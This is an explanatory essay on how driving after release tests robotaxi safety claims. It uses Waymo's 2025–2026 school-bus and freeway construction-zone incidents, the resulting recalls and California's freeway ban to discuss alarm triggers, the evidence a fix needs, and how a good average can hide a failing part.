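A safety case is a prediction that the car will be safe, and driving after release tests it over more miles than any company could afford to drive beforehand. Waymo's cars drive about 4 million miles a week, so they encounter a once-in-a-million-miles situation about four times a week. A test fleet that drives 50,000 miles has about a 5% chance of encountering it.

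A counterexample is an observed event that shows a general property to be false in at least part of the domain. Whether one event is enough to disprove a claim depends on the claim's wording. One video of the car entering a lane closed for construction disproves the claim that it never does so. The claim about people crossing the road allows one injury per 10 million km, so one injury doesn't disprove it, but several within a short distance would. Both claims can still be refuted no matter how long the record is, because the software, the streets and people's habits keep changing. For example, pedestrians might step into the road more readily once they learn that robotaxis stop for them.

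### How warnings arrive

In January 2026, a student in Santa Monica, California, got out of a car in a queue near her school and hurried across the street between two stopped vehicles, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press article *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo student collision*. A Waymo coming the other way at 17 mph (27 km/h) braked but hit her. She reported minor injuries, according to the NTSB, the federal board that investigates transport accidents. The mandatory crash report led NHTSA to open an investigation titled *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026).

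From 17 mph, a reference driver who reacts in one second and brakes at 7 m/s² stops within 11.7 metres. The injury is a counterexample to the claim about people crossing if the student came into view further away than that, or if she came into view closer but the reference driver would already have slowed down for a queue of cars outside a school.

Crash reports leave out dangerous behaviour that hurts nobody. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records that the agency's investigation of cars that passed stopped school buses began with media reports. Waymo's own monitoring had found one such event a few weeks earlier, and cameras on school buses filmed others. Outside cameras are valuable because a car that fails to recognise a construction zone, for example, won't log that it entered one. Engineers can find some of these missed zones by comparing the cars' recorded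 positions with the road authority's schedule of closures.

Near misses and traffic violations are also frequent enough for a company to set a trigger, a count at which it stops and reviews a release. Suppose a fleet wrongly passes an average of one stopped school bus a week, and the company reviews the software whenever it counts five or more in a week. Chance alone will cause a false alarm about once every five years. If a new release raises the average to six a week, there is a 71% chance of an alarm in the first week and a 92% chance within two. By contrast, Waymo's fleet would need 20 months to detect a doubling in pedestrian injuries. The company has to choose the threshold before release, or it will be tempted to explain away each high count.

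### Expanding in stages

California requires companies to test with a safety driver, then without one, before they apply to carry the public. Rules approved in April 2026 require 50,000 test miles in each phase for light vehicles, plus a structured safety case, according to *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* (Fredly, 2026).

If an event doesn't happen in 50,000 miles, the company can be 95% confident that it happens less than once every 17,000 miles or so. Human drivers in Waymo's areas have an injury crash about every 265,000 miles. Driving the 50,000-mile minimum therefore reveals gross faults, but most of the rarer ones will appear after deployment.

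California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the permits, can also restrict or suspend them. Cruise lost both its deployment permit and its permit for driverless testing, according to a California State Assembly paper. Since July 2026, police have been able to send companies a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, under rules described in KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets*.

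### The freeway incidents of 2026

Waymo began offering freeway trips to passengers in California in November 2025, after years of testing. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a car in Phoenix drove past a ramp closure sign into a planned construction zone on 11 April 2026, and five more did so on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved its ability to identify and respond to closures.

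On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where construction was under way. Waymo said the system had put too much weight on avoiding other hazards or had failed to recognise the construction zone. It restricted freeway driving again the next day, and in June it recalled 3,871 vehicles. For a robotaxi, a recall usually means a software update. The new software was better at recognising construction zones, gave them higher priority, and slowed the car down when it might be inside one. Every driverless vehicle had the update by 29 June.

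According to Waymo's filing, its cars began returning to freeways on 25 June. Press accounts, including *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), describe a gradual return from late July. The earlier date may refer to driving without passengers.

The incursions resumed in the autumn, and Waymo counted eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. On 5 November, three cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, a Waymo on Highway 280 tried to get past California Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Waymo updated its software on 6 November so that its cars would encounter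 closed lanes less often. Days later, three more cars entered lanes that cones marked as closed, according to Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*.

On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo from driverless operation on all California freeways, calling it an "imminent hazard to public safety". Nobody reported an injury or a collision in the November freeway incidents. After the ban, Waymo also paused freeway rides in its other markets, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin. On 19 November it filed two recalls, each of which appears to cover its whole driverless fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One concerns closed freeway lanes. The other concerns intersections where police direct traffic by hand, and it followed a collision in which a Waymo obeyed an officer and then briefly lost sight of the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over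 Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

Waymo had finished the update for intersections by 6 November, but at the end of the month it still had no lasting remedy for closed lanes except staying off freeways. It continues to test on freeways with specialists at the wheel. To get the DMV's freeway ban lifted, Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations in their domain, according to *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026).

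### How much evidence a fix needs

Waymo's report on the spring incidents lists 13 incursions but not the number of closures that the cars handled correctly, so readers can't calculate a failure rate. The DMV could ask for evidence that the rate is low. As an invented example, suppose the old software entered one closure in 200, and the company wants to show with 95% confidence that the new software enters fewer than one in 2,000. The cars would have to encounter 6,000 closures without entering any.

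Fifty cars that each pass two construction closures a night would need 60 nights to pass 6,000. If the fix had no effect, one of them would drive into a closure about every second night, and the company would have a 97% chance of finding out within the first week. A fleet of 4,000 cars could pass 6,000 closures in a single night, but if the fix had no effect, about 30 of them would drive into closures that night. The small fleet takes longer, but it puts far fewer road workers at risk before the company finds out that the fix doesn't work.

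The 6,000 closures also have to resemble the ones the cars will encounter later, so closures on dry nights in Phoenix are not enough evidence that the cars can handle closures on wet evenings near San Francisco.

### School buses in Austin

The school-bus case is more relevant to people crossing the road, because American drivers must stop for a bus with flashing red lights so that children can cross. Waymo's cars have a feature that moves them out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which also gives Waymo's account, a software release on 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicts what others will do, and only then did the feature begin to cause problems at school buses. Some cars that had stopped for a bus calculated that they were blocking it and drove on.

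Waymo found the first known case through its monitoring on 22 September, and in October its engineers traced a rise in such events to the new behaviour. The company updated all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November and filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. It knew of no collisions.

The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations in which Waymo cars illegally passed school buses. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) describes one in which a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. In December, Waymo tested its software with the district's buses. But *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) reports that the district had counted 24 violations by mid-January, the latest on 12 January.

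NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings about the incident. An empty Waymo stopped for the bus and prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and there were no crashes.

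The November software fix may well have worked here, since the car did stop. The failure came from a remote worker 1,000 miles away, but the children were in the same danger. The car could have passed a test of its software alone, so a claim about how it treats people crossing has to cover the remote staff too.

The NTSB is also investigating an incident on 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a query covering 2,895 vehicles into whether the recall had been adequate. Most of the incidents it had identified took place after Waymo completed the update. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, and the query is not a finding that the recall was inadequate, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

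The fix may have helped even if most of the incidents came after it. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks, while nearly a year passed between the update and the query. Suppose there were 20 incidents in those nine weeks and 30 in the next 30 weeks of school. Then 60% of the incidents came after the fix, yet the weekly rate fell by more than half. To judge how much the update helped, NHTSA needs to know how many school buses the cars met in each period. But any clear case after the update shows that the cars do not always stay stopped for a school bus.

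### A good average with a failing part

A fleet can be much safer than human drivers overall and much more dangerous in one kind of situation. Suppose 0.1% of its miles carry 50 times the human risk of an injury crash, and the rest carry 5% of it. Its overall risk, as a fraction of the human risk, is

0.001 × 50 + 0.999 × 0.05 = 0.05 + 0.04995 ≈ 0.10.

The rate is 90% below the human one, although half of the remaining risk comes from one mile in a thousand.

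Over 10 million miles, human drivers with four injury crashes per million miles would have 40 crashes, and this fleet would have about four. Two of those four would happen within the same 10,000 miles of dangerous driving, where human drivers would average 0.04 crashes. An analyst who separated those miles from the rest would notice the excess at once, but she would need to know which miles to separate, and with only four crashes she might see no pattern.

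The average also depends on how often the cars meet the dangerous situation, which can change as the company expands:

| Share of miles in the dangerous part | Overall risk compared with human drivers |
| --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 90% lower |
| 0.5% | 70% lower |
| 1% | 45% lower |
| 2% | 5% higher |

The car drives equally well in all four rows. A company that moves into a city with twenty times as many such miles could lose its whole advantage even if its software stays the same.

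These numbers are not estimates for Waymo. Nobody knows how much more likely its cars are to injure someone in a closed freeway lane.

### What a counterexample should change

Companies usually change the software first. This is the best response if engineers have found the cause and the fix also works in related situations. The June update addressed the causes that Waymo had identified, but cars still entered closed lanes in the autumn. If many rare hazards together make up a large share of the risk, as the heavy-tail argument holds, engineers should expect some fixes to cover little more than the incident that prompted them.

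Narrowing the operational design domain works sooner than fixing the fault, because nobody has to understand the fault first. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo found in 2026 that on faster roads its cars might slow down for a flooded lane but not stop. While it worked on a remedy, Waymo tightened the weather limits and updated the maps, according to NHTSA. The Austin school district had asked Waymo to stay off the roads when buses were picking up or dropping off students, and Tanya Topka, director of NHTSA's defects office, asked the company whether it would. The car must be able to recognise the boundary. A car that overlooks cones cannot follow a rule to avoid lanes closed with cones, but it can stay off freeways, because they are on its map.

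Sometimes the problem is the wording of the claim. Before deciding on the school-bus recall, Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers pass buses illegally. On 12 January, five other vehicles passed the same bus, so Waymos might do this less often than human drivers, even though they don't always stay stopped. A company may have good reasons to switch to a weaker claim like this, but it should announce the change and test the new claim on data it collects afterwards. Otherwise it could avoid ever being proved wrong by rewording the claim after each failure.

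A repeated failure should also lower confidence in the method that approved the fix. Suppose a reviewer is 90% sure that a fix works once it has passed the company's tests. If it works, there is a 10% chance of another incident within four months, and if it doesn't, a 90% chance. After another incident, her confidence falls to

(0.9 × 0.1)/(0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 50%.

She should then look at everything else that relies on the same tests. The claim about people crossing covers only streets where the car drives at up to 50 km/h, so no freeway incident can refute it. But if the prior confidence in that claim came from the same tests, and she lowers it from 90% to 50%, the conservative Bayesian formula requires 33 million km without an injury instead of 8.3 million.

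### Two readings of the ban

The ban can be read as proof that average crash rates are misleading, because Waymo was reporting 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers when California called its freeway driving an imminent hazard. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that constant changes to the software and vehicles make it hard to draw firm conclusions from past miles. He also thinks robotaxis will have to be far safer than human drivers to expand.

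The episode can also be read as a case where the safeguard worked. The DMV acted six days after the cars entered the closure on Highway 101, before anyone was hurt, and Waymo extended the pause to states where no regulator had ordered it. Because the evidence before release is incomplete, it is useful for the state to be able to withdraw a permit.

Both readings are partly right, but the averages misled only people who applied them to freeways. Waymo's figures cover surface streets, so the ban doesn't contradict them. The safeguard deserves more credit for November than for October, because Waymo's own count of closed-lane incidents starts on 1 October, nearly six weeks before the ban. A stricter trigger would probably have ended the freeway service sooner. The cars had already been through one round of restriction, repair and return. Luck may be part of the reason nobody was hurt in the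 meantime, since the DMV was concerned that the cars were entering zones with workers and equipment in them.

A trigger can also be too sensitive. When Waymo pauses freeway service, some passengers take longer trips on surface streets, which have more pedestrians, and others may drive themselves. If the cars are safer than human drivers on most freeway miles, a long pause over a minor fault could cause more injuries than it prevents. Avoiding only the stretches with planned roadworks would disrupt fewer trips, but it works only if the company learns of closures in time. Its cars had already driven into planned closures in Phoenix.

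### A list of what has gone wrong

Each of these incidents gives testers a scenario they can run again, together with a criterion:

| Incident | Scenario for the list | The car passes if it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Phoenix, April 2026 | A sign closes a freeway ramp for planned work | Does not take the ramp |
| Bay Area, May 2026 | Cones close the next lane while another hazard lies ahead | Stays out of the closed lane |
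| Highway 280, November 2026 | Patrol cars hold back traffic in all lanes | Stays behind them |
| Police directing traffic, 2026 recall | Something blocks the view of an officer who has just given a signal | Does not proceed until it is safe |
| School buses, autumn 2025 | The car appears to be blocking a bus with its stop arm out | Stays stopped |
| Austin, January 2026 | A remote assistant wrongly answers that the bus has no active signals | Still stays stopped |
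| Santa Monica, January 2026 | A student hurries out between queued cars near a school | Avoids her if the reference driver would |

Nobody could have written all of this table before release, but as a record of what people have learned, it can save a company from having to learn the same thing twice. The school-bus fault appeared when a new way of predicting traffic interacted with an old feature for making way. If the list had included a stopped school bus, testing both the old and new releases on it might have exposed the change before a car encountered children boarding.

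Testers should vary each recorded incident, for example by changing the spacing of traffic cones, the light and the traffic in the next lane, and keep some versions out of training. If the car passes the versions used in training but fails the others, the engineers have not fixed the underlying fault.
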